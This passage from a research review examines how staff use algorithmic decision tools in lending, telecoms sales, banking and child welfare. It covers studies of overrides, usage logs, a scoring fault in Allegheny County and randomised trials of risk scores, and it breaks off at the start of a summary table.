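Loan consultants at a large banking group had even less influence over the result. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 39 of them during 2019, along with 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending software. The researchers also attended meetings and visited the bank several times.

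An earlier version of the software was a decision support tool whose recommendations consultants could ignore. The version launched in 2017, which Strich and colleagues call CleverLoan, approved or rejected loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. Consultants typed in the customer's details and passed on the decision, which they couldn't override. CleverLoan was therefore no longer decision support in the sense used here, but it shows what happens when staff have to explain a decision they have no power over.

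According to Strich and colleagues, European law required the lending rules to be comprehensible and open to checking. But only a few people at the supplier knew the rules, and they didn't share them with the bank's consultants or managers. The consultants got a guideline for talking with customers. Strich and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. CleverLoan rejects him because his debts are too high, and the consultant follows the guideline and suggests applying again once he has paid them off.

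The software wrote this explanation for the customer, and the explanation gives him something to do next. It wouldn't let the consultant check the decision, because she doesn't know how much debt the rules allow or what else counted against him. When CleverLoan approved a loan, the guideline also suggested other products for her to sell.

Some consultants had come from reception or the service desk and could do the job only because the software made the decisions. They mostly liked this arrangement. One was glad to show customers the rejection on the screen, because that ended the discussion. Another followed the guideline's wording when explaining things, so that customers would at least feel well advised. These consultants were telling the truth when they said they had no choice, unlike Lipsky's officials, who sometimes said so when they did have one.

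The guideline didn't always satisfy customers. One of the newer consultants admitted that they sometimes struggled to explain a decision convincingly because it came from a score in the background. When they were stuck, they could ask the supplier by live chat or video. They liked this partly because their colleagues didn't have to know they had asked.

Consultants who had made lending decisions before CleverLoan was introduced tended to resent it. Several felt reduced to entering data. They considered the guidelines too shallow for complicated questions, and one said that newer staff couldn't explain a rejection because they didn't know what the system evaluated. The experienced consultants had no access to the rules either. Their years of lending may have helped them guess, but their criticism of newer staff may also have reflected a wish to protect their own status.

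Some consultants had guessed the rules well enough to get round them. After the refugee crisis of 2015, the system identified a higher risk of default among people who had recently moved to Germany. With the approval of the supplier's board, it began to reject anyone who had lived there for less than six months. A consultant told the researchers that changing one year of residence to two could turn a rejection into an approval, because CleverLoan didn't necessarily verify the entry. This doesn't quite fit a six-month limit, so the rule may have changed, or the consultant may have misunderstood it slightly but still found a change that worked.

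The supplier could see when someone received a rejection and then altered the data. Its former chief executive said it usually did nothing about a single consultant but responded to a cluster in one branch. Some of the changes were corrections of typing mistakes, which makes the manipulation harder to count.

Unlike the Allegheny staff, the bank's consultants had no official way to override the tool, so they could change a decision they disagreed with only by entering false information. They did this even though the tool's rules were hidden from them. A formal way to object might have made false entries less tempting, but it would also have brought back some of the personal judgement the bank wanted to remove. The bank had blamed bad loans on inconsistency in those judgements, and one consultant's reason for outsmarting the system was that a customer might seem nice. Strich and colleagues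 report that defaults fell under CleverLoan.

### Sales staff who pretended to use predictions

*Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) draws on two years of fieldwork at a large telecoms company to examine what followed when data scientists introduced algorithms to predict customers' needs from large sets of past data. The data scientists were unfamiliar with sales. The 100 account managers knew their business customers personally, took them to lunch and sporting events, and kept track of their family lives.

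The account managers claimed to be using the algorithms to find sales opportunities, but they made little use of them. *Wrenching changes* (2020), an account of the research from Cambridge Judge Business School at the lead author's university, reports that the data scientists hid this from management and declared the new approach a great success. Management believed them and introduced the approach in full. The company eventually made the account managers redundant.

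This symbolic compliance had unusually severe consequences, because the telecoms staff lost their jobs. The Dutch intelligence officers instead gained influence when managers credited an algorithm with their work.

Pachidi and colleagues argue that the two groups' pretences reinforced each other. When account managers played along, the data scientists could more easily claim success, and each claim made it harder to admit that nobody was using the predictions. This seems plausible, but a study of one company can't show that the account managers would have kept their jobs if they had objected openly, since management might have wanted a smaller sales force anyway.

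The pretence could also distort the evidence about whether the predictions worked. Suppose an account manager hears over lunch that a customer is opening a second office, sells it 50 phone lines, and records the sale as one that the algorithm suggested. The sales figures would then make the algorithm look good. These account managers seem to have had little interest in testing the algorithms, even though chasing bad leads wasted effort. They hardly used the new approach, so it could not be tested fairly.

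Pachidi and Huysman (2024), in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*, describe a telecoms sales department where account managers and data scientists disagreed about what was worth knowing, and neither group could combine its way of judging customers with the other's. Showing account managers the reasons for a prediction might therefore not have helped much. If one had read on a screen that a customer would probably need more lines because similar firms had bought them, but had learned over lunch that the customer was about to lay off staff, she would still have trusted what she learned over lunch. She might have wanted a way to tell the data scientists about the layoffs more than she wanted their reasons.

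### Bankers and their calculations

*When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) is a two-year ethnography of four groups in an investment bank. The bankers used software to structure and process financial data. Anthony was interested in when such professionals, who are generally expected to understand their tools well, "black box" a tool, trusting it without understanding how it works. The groups had two distinct ways of checking whether a financial analysis was sound. A difference between employers can't explain this, because all four groups worked for the same bank.

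In the dissertation *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, Anthony (2018) observes that complex tools contain assumptions that workers would once have made themselves. For example, an analyst might value a company with software that assumes the company's profits will grow by 3% a year. Choosing the figure herself would make her think about the company's prospects, but if the software fills it in, she can check all the arithmetic without ever asking whether 3% is reasonable.

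An explanation that named the growth rate as the biggest influence on the valuation would direct the banker to the right input, but she would still have to question the rate itself. Bankers have no quick test comparable to a doctor's examination of a patient, and it may be years before she can tell from the company's profits whether the valuation was right.

### Who received the reasons

The interview study *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) found that explanations in companies mainly served engineers who were checking models, not the people the models affected. One practical reason is that an engineer who sees that a lending model depends too heavily on one entry can change the model, while a loan consultant who sees the same thing can only report it. Companies may since have shown explanations to more of their staff and customers.

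CleverLoan fits this pattern because the supplier did not share the rules and gave the bank a script instead. The table compares what people in these studies received with what they needed it for.

| Who | What they received | What they needed it for |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at MultiCo | A match score without reasons, and a separate word cloud of traits | To understand a rejection, and to choose questions for applicants |
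| Applicants at MultiCo | A description of their traits | To see whether they had been given a fair chance |
| Loan consultants | A decision and a guideline for the conversation, without the lending rules | To answer customers and end arguments |
| Telecoms account managers | Predictions about customers' needs | To decide whether the data knew something that they didn't |
| Investment bankers | Results from analytical software | To check a financial analysis before relying on it |
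| Engineers in Bhatt and colleagues' study | Explanations of how a model reached its output | To find faults in the model |

The loan consultants came closest to getting what they needed, although their explanation was of little use for judging the decision. A customer told that his debts are too high may be satisfied even if his length of residence counted against him more, and the consultant would have no way of knowing that she had given him the wrong reason.

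## What override records and usage logs show

Many decision support tools record how staff use them, as the bank's CleverLoan software did. An entry may include the score the worker saw, the decision, the time of each, any reason the worker typed, and sometimes the buttons she clicked. Suppose an entry from a child-welfare hotline shows a score of 18 at 2:05, a decision not to investigate at 2:12, and the typed reason "no current safety concern". The supervisor may have spent those seven minutes reading the report, or taken a phone call and then decided in ten seconds. If the tool had an explanation panel, the entry could show that she opened it, but not whether she read or understood it.

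Allegheny County's records cover thousands of decisions that its hotline staff made with no researcher in the room.

### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

Records usually can't show what a worker would have done with a different score. A fault in the Allegheny tool came close to showing this. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some of its database queries returned zero when the true number was higher, so the model might score a family with four earlier reports as if it had none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the family's correct history themselves.

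De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared two scores for each referral, the county's term for a report about one or more children. The shown score, S̃, appeared on the screen. The assessed score, S, is the model's output on corrected data. The tool understated the risk when S̃ < S and overstated it when S̃ > S.

If workers had relied only on the number on the screen, the assessed score would have made no difference. For any shown score s, they would have screened in the same share of referrals whether s was too low, correct or too high:

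Pr(screen in | S̃ = s, S > s) = Pr(screen in | S̃ = s, S = s) = Pr(screen in | S̃ = s, S < s)

The records cover 11,802 referrals up to December 2017 and show a different pattern. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the others.

Workers also followed "mandatory screen-in" flags less often when the flags were wrong. They screened in 57% of the referrals flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged referrals.

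Staff took some account of the tool. Before its launch, they screened in 58% of the referrals that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards they screened in 71% of such referrals, while the share of all referrals screened in stayed at around 45%.

### Whether workers noticed the mistakes

These results could occur without anyone recognising a wrong score. Suppose a screener reads that there were four earlier reports, hears something worrying on the phone and decides to recommend an investigation. She then sees a score of 12 that should have been 17. She may never wonder why it is so low, but in the data she appears to have corrected the tool. The comparison shows only that she used information besides the score.

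Answering a call and completing the report took 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

The fault probably hid more risk in families with long histories, because a query that wrongly returns zero gives the model a wrong count only for families whose true count is higher. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the errors weren't random: other information about a case partly predicted how wrong its score would be.

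They therefore compared referrals with the same assessed score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers were still more likely to screen in families whose shown scores had been too low. After investigating, the county was also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an earlier case. These families seem to have been at higher risk for reasons that even the corrected score did not capture. This suggests that workers made sound decisions about them, but it also makes the fault a less clean natural experiment.

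Another weakness of the assessed score is that the county calculated it later, when the record might have changed, for example because someone had identified a different perpetrator. Fogliato and colleagues expect such changes to have had little effect on scores. But an investigation can reveal that the record was wrong, so some assessed scores may be too low because staff had screened the family in.

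The reanalysis also shows how unevenly the fault affected the mandatory flag. The table counts referrals after the launch.

| What the screen showed | Corrected data would produce a flag | Corrected data would not produce a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 891 | 41 |
| No flag | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The flag was missing from more than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had it but appeared by mistake on only 41. The evidence that workers caught understated risks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they resisted false alarms. If the 2020 analysis included a similar number of mistaken flags, the gap between 57% and 66% is about four referrals.

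The 41 mistaken flags may even have misled staff. The odds that workers would screen in these referrals were about two and a half times as high as for similar referrals with no flag, though the difference fell short of the strict significance threshold that Fogliato and colleagues had set. This is compatible with the earlier result, because staff could follow mistaken flags less often than correct ones and still investigate more families than they would have without the mistaken flags. It would also fit what Allegheny staff said in interviews about sometimes agreeing with the tool against their own judgement.

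Workers screened in referrals that should have had a flag about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. If the flag itself had caused the increase after the launch, they should have screened in fewer of the referrals without one. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these unflagged referrals still showed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to families' histories in general. A long-term trend seems less likely, because the researchers found no similar change between 2015 and the first half of 2016.

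The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have exposed the fault or made it harder to notice. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" would have looked obviously wrong to a screener who had just read about four earlier reports. But a screener who trusted the explanation might not have opened the family's file. Staff made up for many of the wrong scores without an explanation, apparently by using the files it would have summarised.

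### New and experienced screeners

Many of these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. To find out, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into 11 senior staff who had worked there before and after the launch, 16 junior staff who had started after it, and 49 temporary staff, who handled about a quarter of the referrals.

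Senior screeners screened in more referrals than their colleagues did at the same displayed score, even after Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the allegations and other details of the case. Less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely, but the study found no evidence that senior staff were better at compensating for the fault.

This is mildly reassuring about newer staff, although a comparison of 11 people with 16 could easily miss a difference. The junior screeners also worked alongside experienced colleagues, so the result can't show what would happen in an office where nobody remembered working without a score. The records contain no good measure of whether maltreatment had occurred, so we don't know whether the senior screeners' extra investigations were necessary.

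### Racial gaps in scores and decisions

A different research team, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), used the county's records to examine what would happen if the tool decided by itself. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* compares workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else.

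Shortly before the team presented the paper, the county told them it used different data for its own analysis. The team's identifiers for individual children contained errors, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. The county sent new files, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations with them. The number of entries after the launch, each for one child in one referral, fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

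| | Original paper | Extended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
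| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The racial gap was still much smaller in workers' decisions than under the hypothetical policy, so the main finding held. The accuracy result reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either the tool or the workers were more accurate. An apparent rise of about ten points in the screen-in rate after the launch also disappeared.

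The accuracy figures were open to doubt. In these figures, a decision to investigate is correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But investigating a family changes the chance of both outcomes, and staff were mostly judging immediate safety rather than either outcome.

The workers' smaller gap might have been a side effect of investigating fewer families. In the extended analysis, workers screened in about 47% of the Black and white children, while the imaginary policy would have screened in about 59%. Fogliato and colleagues controlled for this by having their imaginary policy screen in as many referrals as workers did. The tool alone would then have screened in 66% of referrals that involved a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Workers screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. These figures count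 referrals, not children, but they support the same conclusion.

In the extended analysis, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool existed, close to the later 7.1, so staff may have continued to make decisions much as they had before. The claim that workers reduced disparities in the tool suggests instead that they saw skewed scores and corrected them.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a researcher's summary of the project, describes workers' accounts that partly support this. Workers thought the tool scored families with a long history of contact with public agencies too high, and that this affected Black families more. A few said they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities, but most thought the smaller gap was an unintended result of looking at each case as a whole. One said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to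 do with what was happening today. The researchers had just shown workers the figures, though, so workers may have thought of some of these explanations only then.

A smaller gap is not necessarily better because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, greater need or risk in one group could justify investigating more of its families.

They also report that supervisors overrode 21.0% of mandatory screen-ins. But their analysis uses corrected scores rather than those shown on screen at the time, so this figure probably includes children for whom there was no flag to override. The number of these children is unclear, partly because Cheng and colleagues believe the wrong scores stopped in December 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova say the fault ended in February 2019.

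### What drug-alert overrides mean

Hospitals have far more override records than child-welfare agencies do, and many of the hospital records concern drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues that found a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit.

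How often alerts stop prescriptions depends heavily on how much they require of the doctor. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialty hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.91% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, and 0.99% of those that triggered a reminder. The comparison is imperfect because the levels covered different kinds of problem, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due only to doctors finding the mandatory alerts more convincing.

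A clinician may also override an alert because of something she knows about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes affect how quickly they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of them, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups differed in how carefully they read alerts.

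The patients' earlier prescriptions suggest another explanation. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient's record showed earlier use of this type of painkiller, but only 4% (37 of 949) when it didn't. They may have known that a patient had taken the drug safely, or they may have renewed an old prescription without much thought, and the override record would look the same in either case.

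Some alerts should not have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts physicians to verify a patient's home medicines. It appears if a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part. The physician can reasonably dismiss it, and her dismissal doesn't show how she responds to useful advice.

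Someone has to review the patients' charts to find out whether overrides were appropriate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admitted patient. Reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, and the centre withdrew the system and redesigned it.

Suppose a doctor at such a hospital receives 100 alerts, of which eight matter, and overrides 87. The 13 she accepts could include all eight important alerts or none of them, and her override rate would be 87% either way. The 92% figure makes a high override rate easier to defend, but it doesn't show which alerts the clinicians overrode.

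### What clicks on an explanation could show

Override rates also don't show whether anyone used an explanation. A click log could at least show whether a worker opened one. But it wouldn't help with the Allegheny tool, which had no explanation to open, or with the stars in TREWS, the sepsis alert, which needed no click.

When staff open an explanation matters as much as how often they do. Suppose staff open the explanation panel for 50 of 1,000 alerts, but in 40 of those cases they have already made their decision. Those 40 explanations can't have affected the decisions, though they may have helped someone write a note or answer a colleague. Only the other ten could have helped staff judge the output before deciding.

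The 950 unopened panels would not show that staff were careless, since they may have agreed with the output or found it quicker to examine the patient. A high opening rate can also mislead if managers require staff to open every panel or the software opens it automatically. The time a panel stays open helps a little, because half a second is too short to read five factors. But a panel may stay open for five minutes because the user has left the room.

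Clinicians probably open explanation panels more often for difficult or surprising cases, so comparing cases with opened and unopened panels would not separate the effect of the explanation from differences between the cases.

### Why typed reasons are weak evidence

Many systems prompt workers to give a reason when they override them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of them and had to choose a reason from a list. They chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" 283 times, "will review chart" 188 times and "will discuss with patient" 179 times.

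In almost 88% of the overrides, therefore, clinicians promised another step rather than rejecting the advice. The click doesn't show that the clinician took that step, and she may have chosen the option that sounded most responsible. Clinicians also typed 98 comments. In some, they wrote that the decision belonged to another physician, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or that they disagreed with the recommendation. None of these reasons was on the list, so a count of only the listed reasons would have missed them.

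The same worker can also leave two different accounts of one case. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* used records from 2,000 child-welfare cases in Washington State. Caseworkers had written notes about each family and rated its risks from 0 to 5 on a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. Researchers on an earlier project had converted the notes into ratings, so they could be compared with those on the form. The study looked for cases where the notes described at least moderate risk but the form recorded none, and for cases where the notes described little or no risk but the form recorded moderate or higher risk.

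The form recorded no risk from an unsafe home in 31.5% of the cases where the notes described one. The figure was 27.2% for economic hardship and 3.7% for medical neglect. The largest mismatch was in the other direction, with the form recording at least moderate risk in 45.35% of the cases where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves.

These mismatches are not necessarily caseworkers' mistakes. A caseworker might record sexual abuse on the form because she believes it happened, then write in her notes that there is no continuing risk because a parent has protected the child. She may have completed the form and the notes at different times, or the form may have had no suitable place for her concern. The researchers who converted the notes into numbers may also have misread some of them.

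The differences matter if an agency uses the form to train a model, because an explanation might then list a safe home as a reason for a low score when the caseworker's notes described an unsafe one. The study also found that the parents' cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of a family's overall risk rating. That item depends on the caseworker's impression, so an explanation that cited it would present her own opinion to her as data.

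The reasons workers type for an override have similar weaknesses, and workers also know that a supervisor may read them. Like the Danish job-centre caseworkers, they may leave out reasons they think it wrong to record. The Allegheny form asked for a reason only when staff departed from a mandatory screen-in, so it could not record when they followed a score they didn't believe.

Workers also may not know their own reasons. The Allegheny screener who changed a recommendation after denying that the score influenced them could have filled in every form honestly and still left a misleading record.

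Typed reasons are most useful when they contain a fact that someone can check. If a supervisor writes "father in jail since March", an analyst can check this against jail records. If many overrides mention absent parents, the developers can find out whether the model gives those parents too much weight. "No current safety concern" is much harder to check, and a supervisor could write it about almost any family she had decided not to investigate.

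## Field trials and natural experiments

Override records show what staff decided with a tool, but not what they would have decided without it. A field trial provides that comparison by randomly choosing which real cases get the tool. Suppose a hotline shows staff the tool's score for a random half of the families reported to it and hides it for the rest. The same staff handle both halves, under the same supervisors and time pressure. If children in the first half end up safer, and there are enough of them to rule out luck, the score is the likely reason.

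Random assignment matters because staff choose when to look at a score. If a team looks mainly when a family worries them, the agency will investigate more of the families whose scores the team saw, even if the scores have no effect. Most trials therefore compare cases where staff could see the score with cases where they couldn't, whether or not anyone looked. Researchers call the difference in outcomes the intention-to-treat effect. In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher divides the cases, such as a launch date or a computer fault like the one in Allegheny County.

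Field trials and natural experiments can test an explanation only if some staff get it and others don't. For example, the hotline's screen could have three versions. The first has no score, the second shows a score of 18, and the third adds that four earlier reports account for most of the score. Comparing the first with the second tests the tool, and comparing the second with the third tests the explanation. Comparing the first with the third tests both at once. Penda Health's trial in Nairobi made the equivalent of this last comparison.

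### A score without reasons in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) compared the first two kinds of screen. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county. The tool and meetings were similar to those in Douglas County, where the filmed teams explained scores away. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read the whole allegation aloud, the supervisor usually looked up the score. For a random half of families, the screen showed no score and the team continued its discussion as usual.

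As in Douglas County, the model used nothing from the new report. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child-welfare services, and workers could already look up nearly all of this history. They knew what kinds of data went into the model, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. They were free to ignore the score, and they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

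Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through the state's hospital records. Hospital visits were a good outcome to measure because, unlike removals from home, they don't directly reflect the agency's own decisions. The study's harm index combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies that better care might have prevented, and visits related to drugs or alcohol.

Children whose teams could see the score did better on this index by 0.05 standard deviations and had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. If the score made no difference when nobody looked at it, the effect where teams did look was about 0.05 / 0.73, or 0.07 standard deviations. Children removed to foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than other children, a gap about nine times as large as the 0.05 effect.

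An earlier draft reported a 29% fall in injury admissions among 3,431 children, excluding those who joined late in the trial and had only a few months of hospital data. The exclusion is reasonable, since a child followed for three months has little time to get hurt, but the researchers had not registered it in advance and now report the full sample. They had registered the kinds of hospital visit, but not the index that combines them. The result for the index is only just significant (p = 0.046), so a different reasonable choice might have made it non-significant.

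### Better decisions with the same adherence

Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, and having it did not make them investigate more of the children with high scores. An analyst who measured only adherence would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

At each level of risk, teams with access to the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate than teams without it. In the earlier draft, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The investigators didn't know the scores, so they can't have looked harder because a score was high. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards when the team had access to the score, though that result was statistically weaker.

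Grimon and Mills looked for the reason in the teams' notes. When a score was available, teams seem to have paid more attention to family structure and to what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where workers said they were unsure. The researchers suggest that the score saved workers some effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new allegation in light of it.

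This would mean that workers used the score to direct their attention rather than as a recommendation. It fits the two decisions that changed in Douglas County, where caseworkers who saw a high score went back to evidence they already had. But the notes are weaker evidence than the hospital records. The earlier draft found only a small, uncertain drop in discussion time, so any effort saved on the family's history must have gone mostly into other parts of the conversation. Nobody randomised what teams talked about, so a shift in the notes could accompany better decisions without causing them.

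Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had required an investigation above a certain score. They concluded that workers who had the score probably did better than either such a rule or the algorithm alone would have. This comparison is a calculation from the trial's data rather than a result of the trial, which had no group in which the algorithm decided because that was legally and practically impossible.

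The results on race are more tentative, because Black children made up only about 4% of the sample and one of the groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, the rates were about the same.

### Why the Douglas County trial found less

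Fitzpatrick and colleagues evaluated the Douglas County tool in the same trial that produced the recordings. According to Grimon and Mills's summary of an early version of that evaluation, teams with the score spent slightly less time on each discussion and investigated at somewhat different rates. The trial was too small to show whether children fared better, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

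Douglas County's way of assigning the score made its effect on children harder to measure. The county randomised which teams saw the score each day, so a family reported again could get a different assignment. With an even chance each time, half the families whose first team had no score would have a team with the score by their second report, and three-quarters would by their third. Children in the other Colorado county averaged more than two reports during the trial. At that rate, under the Douglas County design, many children in the comparison group would have had a team that saw their score before the researchers measured how they were doing.

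Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each family in the same group for the whole trial. They assigned mothers to groups and placed children in their mother's group, because households in the child-welfare system often split up and recombine. The Douglas County design is still a sensible way to study what a team does with a score in one meeting, but it is a poor way to study what happens to a child over the following year.

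### Supervisors in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a later stage of the process, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score with the usual case records.

Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

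This differs from the Colorado trial, where high-scoring children were no more likely to get an investigation. The stage of the decision may explain the difference. A hotline team decides whether an allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation, which a family's history can't settle. History is more relevant when a supervisor with an open case decides how much help or control a family needs.

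The fall in later reports is encouraging, but reports are a less independent measure than hospital admissions. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents who were reported, so there may be fewer occasions to report them again. Foster care is meant to have this effect for a child in real danger, but an unnecessary placement would reduce reports in the same way.

### Scores in the morning only

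Another county in the western United States introduced a similar tool in December 2021, but its case-management system could display the score only in morning meetings. Teams that met in the afternoon had to decide without it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this accidental split to estimate the tool's effect. Each team had an hour for up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes for each.

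Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals and more likely to choose the less intrusive kind of assessment when they did act. Decisions about high-risk referrals did not change much. The effects were small and faded after the first months, although staff consulted the score more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams had either learned what they could from the tool or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate.

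This design works only if morning and afternoon cases are otherwise alike. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. The teams also received different kinds of report, because a call from a school at 10 a.m. goes to the afternoon team.

The usual remedy is to measure how far the two sessions already differed before the tool arrived and subtract that difference. Haim and Vaithianathan present their study as using this method, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period before the launch, which ruled the method out. They instead adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of the case.

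The results change direction with the sample. Across 12,243 records, teams investigated 46% of referrals when they used the tool and 39% when they didn't. In the 6,845 records behind the main estimates, the unadjusted investigation rate was about six points lower when teams used the tool. In the most fully adjusted estimates, using the tool lowered the rate by about nine points for "low" risk referrals but by only two for "very low" ones, even though those scores should have been the most reassuring.

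The study is therefore weak evidence that the score changed decisions, and even weaker evidence that its influence faded, because fading requires an initial effect. In their earlier draft, Grimon and Mills looked for fading over their 17-month trial and found no sign of it.

The screen coloured each score from green to red. Referrals just above the line between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, though their predicted risk was almost the same. The county had deliberately not told staff what to do at each colour, but some may have taken red as an instruction to investigate.

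### Before and after the launch in Allegheny

Allegheny County introduced its tool for the whole hotline at once, so researchers have had to compare the years before August 2016 with the years after. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 34,000 from after it. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose after the launch, then partly fell back. Accuracy may have dropped slightly for children whom staff decided not to investigate.

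A before-and-after comparison of the county's screening found no significant change in how consistent 11 of the busiest screeners were with each other, though 11 people is a small sample for such a test. The county changed other rules when it introduced the score, including which young children had to get a home visit before staff could dismiss a report, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the score from those of the new rules.

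Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked a narrower question that is less exposed to this problem. They looked at the gap between Black and white children and how it changed:

Change in gap = (Black rate − white rate) after the launch − (Black rate − white rate) before it

This calculation excludes anything that changed both groups' rates equally. Before the launch, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, to just under eight. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half.

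Rittenhouse and colleagues also checked their finding on removals using referrals that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate these referrals. Using them as a comparison group gave similar results, which makes it less likely that some wider trend in the treatment of Black families explains the finding.

Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, where the software defaulted to an investigation. A default like this could narrow the gap by pushing staff towards the same decision for every high-scoring family, and the score might have had less effect without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat their results as evidence about recommendations more than about scores alone.

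Stapleton and colleagues reanalysed the county's records over a shorter period after the launch and found that the gap barely changed. They counted children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals and had data from 2010 to 2020, which may include earlier years when the gap was wider. Both teams found that a sizeable gap remained.

### Developers as evaluators

Several of these evaluations involve people who built the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland developed the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, and the centre supplied the scores and the list of families in each group. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning-session study and the Allegheny study of racial gaps. Nobody commissioned the analysis in Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's 2024 working paper, but Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein disclose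 in it that Allegheny County had contracted them to build its tool and that they still worked with the county on other projects.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics arranged for outside scrutiny of the child welfare tool in Douglas County. Its *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes an independent randomised trial of the tool as already under way.

A developer's involvement is less worrying in a randomised trial that measures outcomes from records held by someone else. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool they studied, they registered their trial in advance, and the tool's developers had no access to the hospital data. Researchers have more choices in a natural experiment about which cases to include and what to adjust for, as the morning-session study shows, and a developer may find it easier to believe the analysis in which the tool works.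 Agencies also rely on this research. The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) cites randomised and quasi-experimental studies in guidance that favours such tools.

### Reading the results together

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
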